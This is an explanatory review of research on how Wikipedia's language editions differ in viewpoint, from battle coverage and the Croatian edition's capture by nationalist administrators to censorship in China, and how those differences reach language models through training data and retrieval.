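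Suppose an article's verbs give its own side power scores of +1, +1, 0 and −1, and the enemy scores of +1, 0, −1 and −1. The averages are 0.25 and −0.25, so the gap is 0.5. A positive gap means the editors portrayed their own side as more powerful.

Seven of the 20 editions showed a statistically significant difference between the two sides. The Japanese and Hebrew editions described their own side as having more power and agency than the enemy, and the English edition described its own side as having more agency. The Russian edition's own side scored higher on all three measures, partly because Russian editors often record medals. The verb "award" made up 3% of verbs in favourable descriptions of the Russian side, against 0.02% in the equivalent Japanese descriptions. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions described their own side as having less power and agency than the enemy.

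The other 13 editions showed no significant difference. Some had few battles to test, but the results are still far from showing that every nation glorifies its own army.

### Bias, or just an account of who won?

The gaps closely followed the share of battles that each community's side had won. Across the 20 editions, that share had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the power gap and 0.92 with the agency gap, where 1 would mean the editions ranked in exactly the same order on both measures. The Japanese edition's side had won 61% of its battles, the Arabic edition's 31% and the Vietnamese edition's 32%.

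The gaps are hard to treat as a measure of bias, because even an accurate account of a defeat will use weaker verbs for the losing side, such as "retreat" rather than "capture".

Some of the difference does remain after allowing for wins and losses. Xia and Gomez-Zara fitted a statistical model that took account of each battle's outcome and of how people had edited the article, then compared the other editions with the English one:

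| Edition | Own side compared with the enemy | Power gap relative to English, allowing for outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | More power and agency | +0.34 |
| Hebrew | More power and agency | +0.26 |
| Russian | More power and agency, more positive | +0.18 |
| Ukrainian | Less power and agency | −0.21 |
| Arabic | Less power and agency | −0.26 |
| Vietnamese | Less power and agency | −0.40 |

But the model doesn't distinguish a narrow defeat from a rout, and it explains only about 16% of the variation in the power gap. A better test would compare articles about the same battle from the two belligerents' editions and from an edition whose community had no part in it. If Vietnamese editors portrayed their own side as less powerful than, say, Finnish editors did, the outcome of the battle couldn't explain the difference.

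Xia and Gomez-Zara think their results complicate the earlier finding of ingroup bias, since some editions portray their own side as the weaker one. But the two findings may not conflict, because an edition can portray its own side as less powerful without portraying it as less virtuous.

A national history can flatter its own side by showing a weak army resisting a much stronger invader. The wording fits this reading. When Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editors gave their own side high scores, typical words were "resist", "defend" and "protect", and when they gave it low scores, "fail" and "unable". A side with little power also bears little responsibility, and Oeberst and colleagues found that editors played down their own groups' responsibility. Of the three measures, sentiment comes closest to favouritism, and only the Russian edition stood out on it.

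Sentiment is also the least reliable measure. Native speakers checked 50 sentences per language, and their judgments of power matched the verb list in about 70% to 80% of well-translated cases in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Their judgments of sentiment matched it much less often. The list comes from American film scripts and newspaper articles, so it may miss what a verb implies in a Japanese or Arabic history. Translation could also have changed some verbs, though a second translation program gave similar results.

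### Editions with no side in the war

Xia and Gomez-Zara also compared how editions described battles that neither edition's community had fought in. They turned each article into a network that connects two people, units or countries when one acts on the other, and attached the three scores to each. The networks were very similar, at 0.7 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers suggest that editors writing about their own country's wars could consult uninvolved editions.

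That is sensible advice, but the similarity has several possible explanations. Editors with no stake in a war may have independently arrived at the same account, translated the same English article, or written too little to disagree about much. Because the calculation left out every battle in which either community had fought, it can't show how much less similar the accounts are when the communities fought each other.

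Alliances seem to affect how an edition portrays a battle less than nationality does. No edition portrayed its country's allies significantly differently from the enemy, although this test had fewer battles to draw on.

### Romanian history and its sources

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examines where accounts come from, which verb scores do not measure. It compares the sources in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, which Wallachia (now part of Romania) fought against Hungary in 1330. Of the 119 sources collected from those articles as of February 2026, only two appeared in more than one edition.

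They then had Google's Gemini model read the text around each citation and decide whether editors used the source to support a Romanian account of heroic defence, a Hungarian account of a treacherous trap, a neutral account or a contested one. In the Romanian article, 91% of citations supported the Romanian account and 2% the Hungarian one. In the Hungarian article, 23% supported the Romanian account and 25% the Hungarian one, while about half supported neither. The English article leaned towards the Romanian account, with 32% of citations supporting it and none supporting the Hungarian one.

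Creanga and colleagues call the lack of shared sources "citation isolation" and argue that it drives the differences between accounts. But the Hungarian editors wrote a balanced article even though they shared almost no sources with the Romanian editors. Relying on national sources may make a one-sided article easier to write, but it doesn't make one inevitable. It is also unclear whether Romanian and Hungarian editors share more sources on uncontested topics, because the researchers didn't include any for comparison.

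Two people checked Gemini's classifications of citations in their native languages, one covering Romanian and English and the other Hungarian. They mostly agreed with the classifications, but Creanga and colleagues acknowledge that the checkers may have shared the national views the study was trying to measure.

### Accounts that change over time

The same researchers followed two other disputes through article versions from 2005 to 2024, usually five years apart. A language model rated each version from 0 to 100, where a higher score meant a more pro-Romanian account.

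The first dispute concerns Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940. The Romanian article's score fell from 76 in 2010 to 55 in 2024. The Russian article's score ranged from 30 to 65 before reaching 72 in 2024. For nearly two decades Russian editors wrote almost nothing about Soviet deportations from the region, and they had added only a little by the 2024 version. Creanga and colleagues speculate that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made some Russian editors more critical of Soviet expansion.

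The second is the Night Attack of 1462, in which Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia, attacked the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. The Romanian article's overall score reached 85 in 2020 and fell to 72 in 2024, when the English article scored 70 and the Turkish one 65. The overall scores had become close, but the articles still differed in emphasis. The Turkish article scored 80 for attention to Vlad's cruelty, and the Romanian one scored 60.

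These numbers are too rough to support much of a political explanation. Taken literally, they would mean that the Russian article on Bessarabia was more pro-Romanian in 2024 than the Romanian one. The overall score depends partly on the model's confidence in its classification, so a higher score can mean a more obvious slant rather than a stronger one. With so few versions of each article, one editor's rewrite could also look like a shift in national opinion. It is safer to conclude that an edition's point of view can change, so a comparison made in one year may not hold ten years later.

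### Which differences are worth keeping?

Callahan and Herring consider diversity across editions "acceptable, even desirable". They think several accounts can be equally true, and that machine translation should help people read other editions rather than make the editions alike.

The case for keeping separate accounts is strongest when they differ in judgment. Vlad fought off an invader and also impaled people, and more evidence won't settle which he deserves to be remembered for most. Callahan and Herring found that Polish editors dwelt on the hardships of famous Poles. An American might think this made them seem less successful, but for Polish readers, overcoming hardship is part of what makes a person admirable, and a single standard biography would lose that view.

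Differences in which facts the editions include need more care. Every article leaves things out, and a Polish reader may reasonably want to know more about Kościuszko's career in Poland than about his reputation in Belarus. Leaving out the deportations is harder to defend, because an article on the Soviet takeover of Bessarabia could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers who had never heard of them. Russian editors could include the deportations and still explain the Soviet government's reasons. An omission is easier to defend if the missing fact wouldn't interest readers than if it would change their minds.

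Factual errors can't be defended in this way. If one edition reports 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, they can't both be right. Creanga and colleagues recommend reporting such a disagreement openly, but they also warn against false balance when one side's claim is plainly untrue. The word "genocide" shows why these cases can be hard to tell apart. It expresses a moral judgment, but it is also a legal term, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, as Global Voices' *The Balkans Reactions to the ICJ's Verdict* (2007) reported. Editors can describe objections to the ruling, but they would be misreporting the law if they presented genocide as merely the Bosnian point of view. Likewise, when a small group with administrative powers filled the Croatian edition with nationalist revisionism, the edition became more distinctive but not more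 valuable.

Automated measures can't separate these cases. "The army captured the fort" gets the same power score whether or not the army captured it, and a count of pro-Romanian citations is the same whether the historians cited are right or wrong. Large differences between editions could come from a healthy variety of judgments or from widespread falsehood. Somebody who knows the history has to read the articles in both languages to find out which, as Callahan and Herring did for 30 pairs, and doing that for 16,058 articles would be a great deal of work.

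## Why does open editing produce diversity in some places and not in others?

All of Wikipedia's language editions run on the same basic software, and nearly all of them let anybody edit. Yet a few nationalists ran the Croatian edition for most of a decade, while a politically mixed group stayed in charge of the Serbian edition, which launched in the same month. Openness alone can't explain this difference. The outcome depends more on who edits, what they can cite, who has power over them, and whether their government interferes.

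### Who turns up

A few people often write most of an article, so an article with many contributors may still mainly express the views of a few. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) cites earlier research on Wikipedia's article about the 2007 Virginia Tech massacre. The most active 10% of contributors wrote more than 60% of the text, while 69% of contributors edited the article only once or twice.

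Editors are also concentrated in a few countries. The University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is ‘shaped by Wikipedia editors’* (2015) describes research by Mark Graham, Ralph Straumann and Bernie Hogan, who traced the origins of edits to about 708,000 articles about places, in 44 languages, from 2001 to February 2013. People in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy made nearly half of the edits, and the Netherlands had more editors than all of Africa.

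Internet access explains part of the difference. Countries with more broadband had more participation, and broadband seemed to matter more once a country had about 450,000 connections. But even editors in low-income countries were more likely to write about rich, well-connected places than about their own. Graham thinks places with plenty of online information attract still more of it.

This seems to conflict with the self-focus bias that Hecht and Gergle found, but editors don't always come from the region their edition focuses on. A Kenyan who edits in English joins a community that writes mostly about the United States and Britain, and may well end up improving articles on American films.

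Bilingual people have a good reason to write in English, since more people will read their work. Callahan and Herring saw signs of this when they concluded that Poles had written many of the English articles about famous Poles. This makes the English edition more diverse, but a small edition may lose one of its few potential writers.

More recent figures also show a concentration in rich countries. Baker, Al-Qrize and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, examined 80 English articles, half of them on controversial subjects, and 20 Arabic ones, from January 2021 to March 2025. They collected what the most active editors had made public about themselves, for a total of 800 article-editor pairs. In 67.9% of the pairs, the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan, according to the available location data. In 14.2%, the editor publicly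 identified as female.

The true share of women could be higher, because some women don't state their gender, and a prolific editor can appear in several pairings. The sample is also too different from Graham's to show whether the geographic imbalance has shrunk since 2013.

Baker and colleagues found less editing, fewer reversals of other people's edits and less active debate in the Arabic articles. There may have been too few editors to have an argument. That seems at least as likely as agreement among them, because Arabic speakers live in many countries with very different governments.

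### What editors can cite

Even an edition with plenty of willing editors depends on published sources. Johnson and Lescak point out that some languages have few such sources, or few available online. Editors in those languages often have to rely on foreign sources, and their articles may take on a foreign point of view.

Suppose a Yoruba speaker wants to write a Wikipedia article about a festival in her town. Thousands of people could tell her what the festival means, but if the only published account is by a British anthropologist, she is supposed to summarise that. She is free to edit, but the rules exclude most of what she knows because it is unpublished.

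Johnson and colleagues note that some communities can draw on open-access research and news from a range of viewpoints in their own language, while others have very little. The Wikipedia Library, which gives editors access to publications, doesn't offer support in every language.

Each edition's editors also decide for themselves which of the available sources to trust. An article's tone is fairly easy to check by reading it, but the due weight of each view depends on which sources count as reliable. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) reports that English Wikipedia had ruled out most Russian state media before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An edition that accepted those outlets could follow the neutrality rule and still describe the war very differently.

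Kurek and colleagues also cite research on articles about Kashmir in the Hindi, Urdu and English editions. The articles differed in coverage and organisation, but editors in all three languages tried to stay neutral and to stop others from pushing a political agenda. The neutrality rule can only work this way if the editors who enforce it want it to.

### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

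On Croatian Wikipedia, from at least 2011 to 2020, the people in charge of enforcing the rules did not enforce them. This is the best-known case of governance capture, in which a group takes over a self-governing community's offices and rules and uses them for its own ends. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs what happened from 15 interviews with Croatian and Serbian editors and with people who work across many editions.

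The founders of the Croatian edition became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of the new administrators, whom the researchers call Admin 1, was practically the only active bureaucrat (a user who can appoint and remove administrators). Users got positions by knowing the right people.

Another member of the group, Admin 2, set up private Discord and Telegram channels where the administrators agreed on their positions before presenting them to everyone else. According to an interviewee who had worked on several misconduct cases, Admin 2 also installed friendly administrators and two "checkusers", who use technical data such as internet addresses to catch people secretly running several accounts. The ruling group on Croatian Wikipedia used such accounts to rig elections, and the checkusers who should have investigated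 this belonged to the group. One of them eventually fabricated data.

Anybody could still try to edit, but administrators could undo the edit and block the editor. One administrator blocked somebody for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor said that administrators kept deleting additions to articles on LGBT topics for supposed faults in language or style. There was no written policy on when administrators could block people, and no procedure for removing an administrator.

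The group's use of this power can be seen in the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the Croatian fascists who governed a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War and murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave academic historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the far lower figures of known Holocaust deniers. An article like this can be impartial in tone and still badly break the rule on due weight.

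### Why the neighbouring editions escaped

Wikipedia's shared Serbo-Croatian edition opened in January 2002, and separate Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions followed within 13 months. In a 2021 report on the Croatian case, the Wikimedia Foundation partly blamed this division into national editions. Kharazian and colleagues reply that the division can't be the whole explanation, because it also produced the Bosnian and Serbian editions, which nobody captured.

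The researchers' first factor is how attractive an edition was as a target. These are monthly averages since 2016:

| Edition | Active editors | Devices used to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 318 | 4 million |
| Croatian | 181 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 44 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 40 | 2 million |

The Serbo-Croatian edition seems to have stayed calm largely because nobody thought it was worth fighting over. The Croatian and Serbian editions each gave nationalists a large audience that cared about a national story. The Serbo-Croatian edition didn't, because few people now call their language Serbo-Croatian or look for an encyclopedia in it. Interviewees described it as a place for "outcasts" and "refugees" from the Croatian, Serbian, and Bosnian editions. One thought it had the fewest readers of the four, but the Bosnian edition had fewer.

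The Serbian edition was as tempting a target as the Croatian one. One of its founders described promoting anyone who stayed and edited for a month to administrator, and anyone who stayed for two months to bureaucrat. This gave power to many people with different politics. One editor recalled that liberals and right-wingers were split about 50–50, and another that no clan ever dominated.

The Serbian edition also had written rules on what administrators could and couldn't do, and procedures for removing them. Voters in administrator elections needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which made it harder to pack a vote with fake accounts. Serbian editors also had a local non-profit, Wikimedia Serbia. Such organisations rarely get involved in what articles say, but their outreach brings in new people and makes a takeover less likely to go unnoticed.

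Kharazian and colleagues conclude that an edition that is an attractive target for takeover is safest with both open access to positions of power and formal rules, at medium risk with only one of these, and at greatest risk with neither. This makes sense because an organised group could take the positions if there were no rules, and the rules may only protect whoever already holds power if no new people can join them.

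But a comparison of two editions can't show how much each factor mattered. Serbian has 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, so the Serbian edition had more potential editors from the start. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, and they conducted all the interviews in English. Two former administrators who reportedly played key roles in the takeover didn't reply to interview requests, so the account comes mostly from people who opposed them.

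An edition can escape capture and still not be neutral. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge nationalist bias in all four editions, and Rogers and Sendijarevic had found a national point of view in the Serbian article on Srebrenica.

### How the takeover ended

Editors complained for years on Wikipedia's cross-edition discussion pages, and the regional press covered the story. In 2018, the news site Balkan Insight published an article on how Croatian Wikipedia had made a concentration camp "disappear". By 2020, largely thanks to volunteers, many of the administrators had lost their positions, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. The Foundation published its report only after this.

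The edition has been recovering slowly. One editor said that the new administrators welcomed his article on Croatia's minority languages, which would have been "impossible" before. The administrators have added basic rules for their own conduct, but in October 2022 the community was still discussing a proposed policy on blocking. One administrator told the researchers that undoing vandalism took so much time that little was left for writing rules.

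The Croatian edition isn't the only case. Editors of the Azerbaijani edition reported misused blocks, fake accounts, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and revisionist articles about the Armenian genocide. The complaint process ended in 2019 with one administrator removed, and the official who closed it admitted that the problems went deeper. People have described similar problems on the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions, in varying detail.

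### When a government interferes

China has restricted access to Wikipedia since 2004. It blocked the Chinese-language edition in 2015 and every edition in 2019. (Mainland readers have Chinese alternatives such as Baidu Baike, which some language models have trained on.)

The restrictions changed who writes the Chinese edition. Gloor, Marcos and colleagues (2015), in *Cultural Anthropology through the Lens of Wikipedia*, gave monthly figures for edits from three places:

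| Place | Edits per month | Population | Edits per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 51,000 | 7 million | about 7,300 |
| Taiwan | 46,000 | 23 million | 2,000 |
| Mainland China | 35,000 | 1.3 billion | about 27 |

Editors in Hong Kong and Taiwan made nearly three-quarters of these edits, though almost all of the people in the three places lived on the mainland. The edition is therefore a very poor guide to the views of people in mainland China.

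A block also affects people who can still edit. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, studied an earlier block that suddenly removed many contributors from the Chinese edition. The remaining editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, even though there was more left to do. Zhang and Zhu suggest that people get more enjoyment from contributing when they are part of a larger group. The study is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on Wikipedia, because the remaining editors hadn't chosen to lose their colleagues. The effect of group size may also help explain why small editions stay small.

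Gloor and colleagues suspected that Chinese censors were editing the Chinese edition too, because Communist heroes were prominent in it. Mao Zedong came first when the researchers ranked historical figures by the links between articles. But this is weak evidence of censors' involvement, because Mao would probably rank high in any Chinese history, whoever wrote it.

In September 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation banned several administrators of the Chinese edition over what it called "infiltration concerns". Kharazian and colleagues write that press reports later accused the administrators of promoting a pro-Beijing viewpoint, interfering in administrator elections and harassing other volunteers, in one case to the point of physical assault. It is unclear whether a government directed any of this. Still, blocking Wikipedia in a country may make a takeover easier, because it removes many of the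 ordinary editors who might have outvoted the group attempting it.

The English edition has coped better with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Kurek and colleagues interviewed 13 experienced editors who worked on its articles about the war. The editors described heavy disruption by accounts on both sides, but saw no conclusive evidence that a state was organising it. Experienced editors who twisted Wikipedia's rules to favour one side did more damage than new accounts, which mostly filled the discussion pages with complaints and personal attacks.

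The English edition defended itself mainly by becoming less open. It allowed only people with more than 500 edits and at least 30 days on Wikipedia to edit articles on the war, a restriction it applied to only four other subjects. The interviewees agreed that this reduced the disruption without ending it, and several were burnt out. It must also have kept out well-meaning new editors, including Ukrainians and Russians who knew things the regulars didn't.

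### Was a closed encyclopedia less biased?

Encyclopædia Britannica is the obvious comparison, since its editors commission articles from experts. Greenstein and Zhu collected articles from both encyclopedias on the same day in June 2012 and found 3,918 pairs on matching topics in American politics. They scored each article with a list of 1,000 phrases that are typical of one party or the other. "Death tax", for instance, is a Republican name for what Democrats call the "estate tax". They used two measures:

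slant = the article's political lean, below 0 if Democratic and above 0 if Republican

bias = the size of the slant, ignoring its direction

The second measure is necessary because opposite slants cancel out. If one article scores −0.2 and another +0.2, their average slant is 0, but their average bias is 0.2.

Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic. Wikipedia leaned further, and its articles were more biased. But they were also much longer, averaging 4,113 words compared with Britannica's 1,778, so they had more room for partisan phrases. About 73% of Wikipedia's articles contained at least one, compared with 34% of Britannica's. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased, though the difference was barely meaningful.

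Wikipedia articles with more revisions were less biased, and the most heavily revised ones were close to Britannica's in bias. But the effect was small: doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, while doubling an article's length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions by 839 people, and Greenstein and Zhu thought even this was too few to remove its bias.

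If so, revision won't reliably make small editions neutral. The average article in this sample had more than four times as many contributors over its lifetime as the whole Croatian edition had active editors in a typical month.

The scores also measure only slant between two American parties, with zero as the midpoint, so an article could score zero and still be wrong. The comparison can't show which encyclopedia would seem fairer to somebody in Lagos or Jakarta.

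### What happens when editors disagree

More revisions might reduce bias because they bring in people with different opinions. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) used about 230,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science to test whether politically mixed groups write better articles.

They estimated each editor's politics from how much text the person had added to articles on American conservatism and on American liberalism. The scores ran from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), and people who had added little stayed near 0. They then calculated how polarized each article's editors were:

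polarization = average of (editor's score − group's average score)²

Four editors with scores of −0.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 have a polarization of 0.5. Four conservatives who all score 0.7 have a polarization of 0, and so do four moderates who all score 0.

A program graded the articles on Wikipedia's six-level quality scale. After controlling for article length, number of edits, and the number and experience of editors, Shi and colleagues found that a one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

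The 19 is less impressive than it sounds, because one unit of polarization is the difference between a group in complete agreement and one split evenly between the two extremes. Among all editors of political articles, polarization was only 0.04. If the 19 is based on the same unit as the formula, an increase of 0.04 would raise the odds of a higher grade by about 12%.

The discussion pages suggest how disagreement might help. The most polarized third of groups discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but in more varied language. Polarized groups also argued at greater length, made fewer abusive comments and cited Wikipedia's rules more often, especially the ones on neutrality and original research. Balance seemed to matter, because disputes were more bitter when a lone editor argued against a like-minded group, and they often ended in a ban, as happened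 to critics on Croatian Wikipedia.

This is consistent with the Serbian editors' view that their mixed politics protected them, but it doesn't prove that disagreement improves articles. Editors chose what to work on, so people who are willing to cooperate with opponents may just be better editors. The estimates of editors' politics are also rough. Someone who writes a lot about conservatism could be a critic of it, and among 28 American editors, the scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with the party they said they supported. The quality grades come from a program that matched human graders 63% of the time, and an article can get a high grade without being fair.

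### Separate editions or shared articles?

Shi and colleagues suggest that opponents work together on Wikipedia partly because it has only one article on each topic. Anyone who wants to revise the English article on climate change has to deal with editors who disagree. Separate editions remove much of this pressure. Croatian nationalists who disliked the usual account of Jasenovac didn't have to convince Serbian editors, most of whom worked on the Serbian edition.

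Open editing seems to produce two kinds of diversity under different conditions. The first, different accounts from different places, requires independent communities, each with enough people who have the time, internet access and published sources to write about their own part of the world. Catalans, Finns and Japanese had these resources and used them, but many speakers of African languages didn't have them. The second, a range of views within one account, requires people who disagree to edit the same article under rules that also bind administrators. This often happens in the English edition on heavily edited political topics.

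The two can conflict, since dividing editors by language often divides them by opinion as well. A self-governing community also has to rely on its own members for criticism, and a small one may not have many critics. Critics on Croatian Wikipedia could not become administrators or remove the existing ones, and it took them most of a decade to get outside help.

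## How do the encyclopedias' gaps and viewpoints reach language models?

People who read Croatian Wikipedia know which encyclopedia they are reading. If they ask a chatbot a question in Croatian instead, the answer may combine what the model learned from the Croatian edition, the English edition and millions of other web pages, without showing which part came from where. Whether the Croatian edition's omissions affect the answer depends on how developers use Wikipedia and how much other text they have.

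### From article to answer

The encyclopedias' gaps and viewpoints reach language models most directly through pretraining. Johnson and Lescak write that many large language models, perhaps all of them, have used Wikipedia's text extensively. Nearly all the training sets that researchers build from Wikipedia include every article, whatever its quality, so they contain bot-written pages about Philippine towns as well as carefully edited biographies.

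Developers can also make a source count for more than its size by repeating it:

share of training = (Wikipedia's words × repeats) ÷ all words used, including repeats

If a model trains once on 1 billion words of Wikipedia and 99 billion words from other websites, Wikipedia's share is 1%. If it trains on Wikipedia three times and the rest once, the share rises to 3 ÷ 102, or 2.9%. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024) note in *Wikimedia data for AI* that developers often give heavy weight to the English edition, which would also give extra weight to what English-language editors find important.

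Wikipedia also affects which other pages a model learns from, so it can influence even a model that isn't trained on any of its articles. In a common filtering method, developers train a small language model on Wikipedia alone and measure how well it predicts each web page. They keep the pages it predicts well, since these resemble an encyclopedia, and discard many of the rest. A forum argument or a transcript of a folk tale could fail this test because of its style, even if it is the best source on its subject.

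Developers use the articles again in post-training and testing, often by turning them into questions with known answers. A model scores well when its answers match the articles. These question sets tend to cover fewer languages than the encyclopedia does.

The last route is retrieval. When somebody asks a question, a program searches for relevant pages and copies passages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The answer can therefore depend on the current version of an article, not just the version in the training data, and on which language edition the program searches. If the program searches only English pages, somebody who asks in Hindi may get the English edition's account translated into Hindi.

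### How much of the training text is Wikipedia?

Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training text for BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018. Wikipedia makes up a far smaller share of newer training datasets because developers have added so much other text from the web.

Chinese Wikipedia supplied roughly one in 2,500 documents (0.04%) in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for this estimate. The paper reports a search of the same documents for writing that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with such writing, which was about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia.

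That figure probably understates Wikipedia's share of a finished model's training data. Developers often add a complete copy of Wikipedia to their web text, and may include it more than once. Other websites also copy its articles, and a count by web address misses those copies.

Wikipedia matters much more in languages with little text online. Jacob Judah's article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia made up more than half of the training data for models translating some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. It also reports that in 2022 a German research team found Wikipedia to be the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages.

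*Crawling Under-Resourced Languages* (Körner, Helfer and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual methods of collecting web pages overlook text in these languages, and it proposes a portal where speakers can contribute to the collection. Until developers find that text, a few Wikipedia editors may write most of the text a model learns from in such a language.

In other small languages, governments supply much of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

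### Two Chinese encyclopedias

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) provides early direct evidence that the choice of encyclopedia can change what a program learns. It compares Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, whose staff review edits before publication. Baidu Baike's editors must register their real names, and on sensitive subjects they may cite only government media.

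The comparison used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Other researchers had already produced embeddings from each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, so any differences came from the text. For each political term, Yang and Roberts calculated

score = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

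They did this with two lists. One set words for stability and prosperity against words for chaos and decline, a contrast that Chinese propaganda often draws between China and Western democracies. The other was a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words. The table shows the standardised difference between the encyclopedias, where 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means that the terms had worse associations in Baidu Baike's text than in Wikipedia's.

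| Terms about | Stability or chaos | Generally good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | +0.06 |
| Social control | +0.70 | +0.68 |
| The Communist Party | +1.05 | +1.39 |
| People the Party praises | +0.59 | +1.17 |

Dissidents were a partial exception, because their names had worse associations in Baidu Baike on the first list but not on the second. Yang and Roberts think this is because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia but fewer pages linking to 12 of the 18 dissidents. Censorship by omission may leave a program with hardly any associations for a name, rather than bad ones.

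Yang and Roberts then tested whether these differences affected how programs label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained the programs on the same labelled examples each time and changed only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was similar, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's for the most accurate type of program, but the mistakes differed. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, all three types of program rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. One program labelled it negative with Baidu Baike's embeddings but positive with Wikipedia's, and the human labeller also called it positive.

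Wikipedia's embeddings also caused political mistakes. When the same type of program used them, it gave a positive label to a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, which the human had labelled negative. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed any of these mistakes.

The experiment shows that the source of the text changed the associations. As Yang and Roberts acknowledge, it can't show how much of the change came from censorship, because the two encyclopedias also have different editors. Chinese Wikipedia's editors, mostly in Hong Kong and Taiwan, might describe the Communist Party differently from mainlanders even without censorship. Current language models are trained on far more than one encyclopedia, so other text could dilute the effect.

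### Who invented the radio?

Russians often credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 21 inventions and discoveries, nearly all disputed between countries, to test whether a model's answer depends on the language of the question.

The researchers wrote open questions ("Who invented the radio?") and questions that named two candidates, then translated them into 12 languages, for a total of 1,380 questions. They put each question five times to 11 models, five from China, five from the United States and one from Europe, and analysed 75,896 answers. A language model recorded which candidates each answer named. A second model, from another developer, gave the same result for 98.4% of these decisions, but no person checked a sample.

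Guey and colleagues assigned each candidate the main language of the country most associated with the claim. These are some of the results:

| Candidate | Invention or discovery | Language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
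| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 86% | 87% |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |

Popov's advantage of 37 percentage points is by far the largest. After allowing for the length of the answer and other factors, Guey and colleagues estimated that asking in the matching language multiplied a candidate's odds of being named by 1.80. The odds are the chance that an answer names the candidate divided by the chance that it doesn't. Multiplying them by 1.80 raises a 50% chance to 64%, but a 98% chance to only 98.9%. The average increase across all candidates was 6.3 percentage points.

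This arithmetic partly explains why the question's language made so little difference for Bell, the Wright brothers, Russia's Mendeleev and Germany's Benz, whom the models named almost every time. But it doesn't explain why models named Thomas Edison in 84% of answers about the light bulb whether or not the question was in English. Perhaps English text influences answers in every language, while Russian text mostly influences answers in Russian.

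Some of the smaller advantages may not mean much. As a control, the researchers included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main candidates all have English as their associated language. Models still named those candidates two to four points more often in English. Meucci's six-point gain in Italian is not much larger than that, but the gains for Popov, Bi Sheng and Santos-Dumont clearly are much larger.

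Only 4.6% of the models' answers hid a dispute altogether by presenting one person as the undisputed inventor. For insulin the figure was 23.6%, and those answers usually denied credit to Romania's Nicolae Paulescu. Naming two candidates in the question reduced such answers from 11.2% to 3.1%, but someone who has never heard of Paulescu can't name him.

### Is this self-focus bias?

Language models mention many countries' candidates more often when people ask in those countries' languages, which resembles Wikipedia's self-focus bias. With both models and Wikipedia, English speakers are less likely to learn about foreign candidates.

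Other editions lack most of the English edition's local articles, but models named the Wright brothers in every language. Much of this contrast comes from the choice of subjects, because the airplane is far better known around the world than a local baseball team such as the Lansing Lugnuts.

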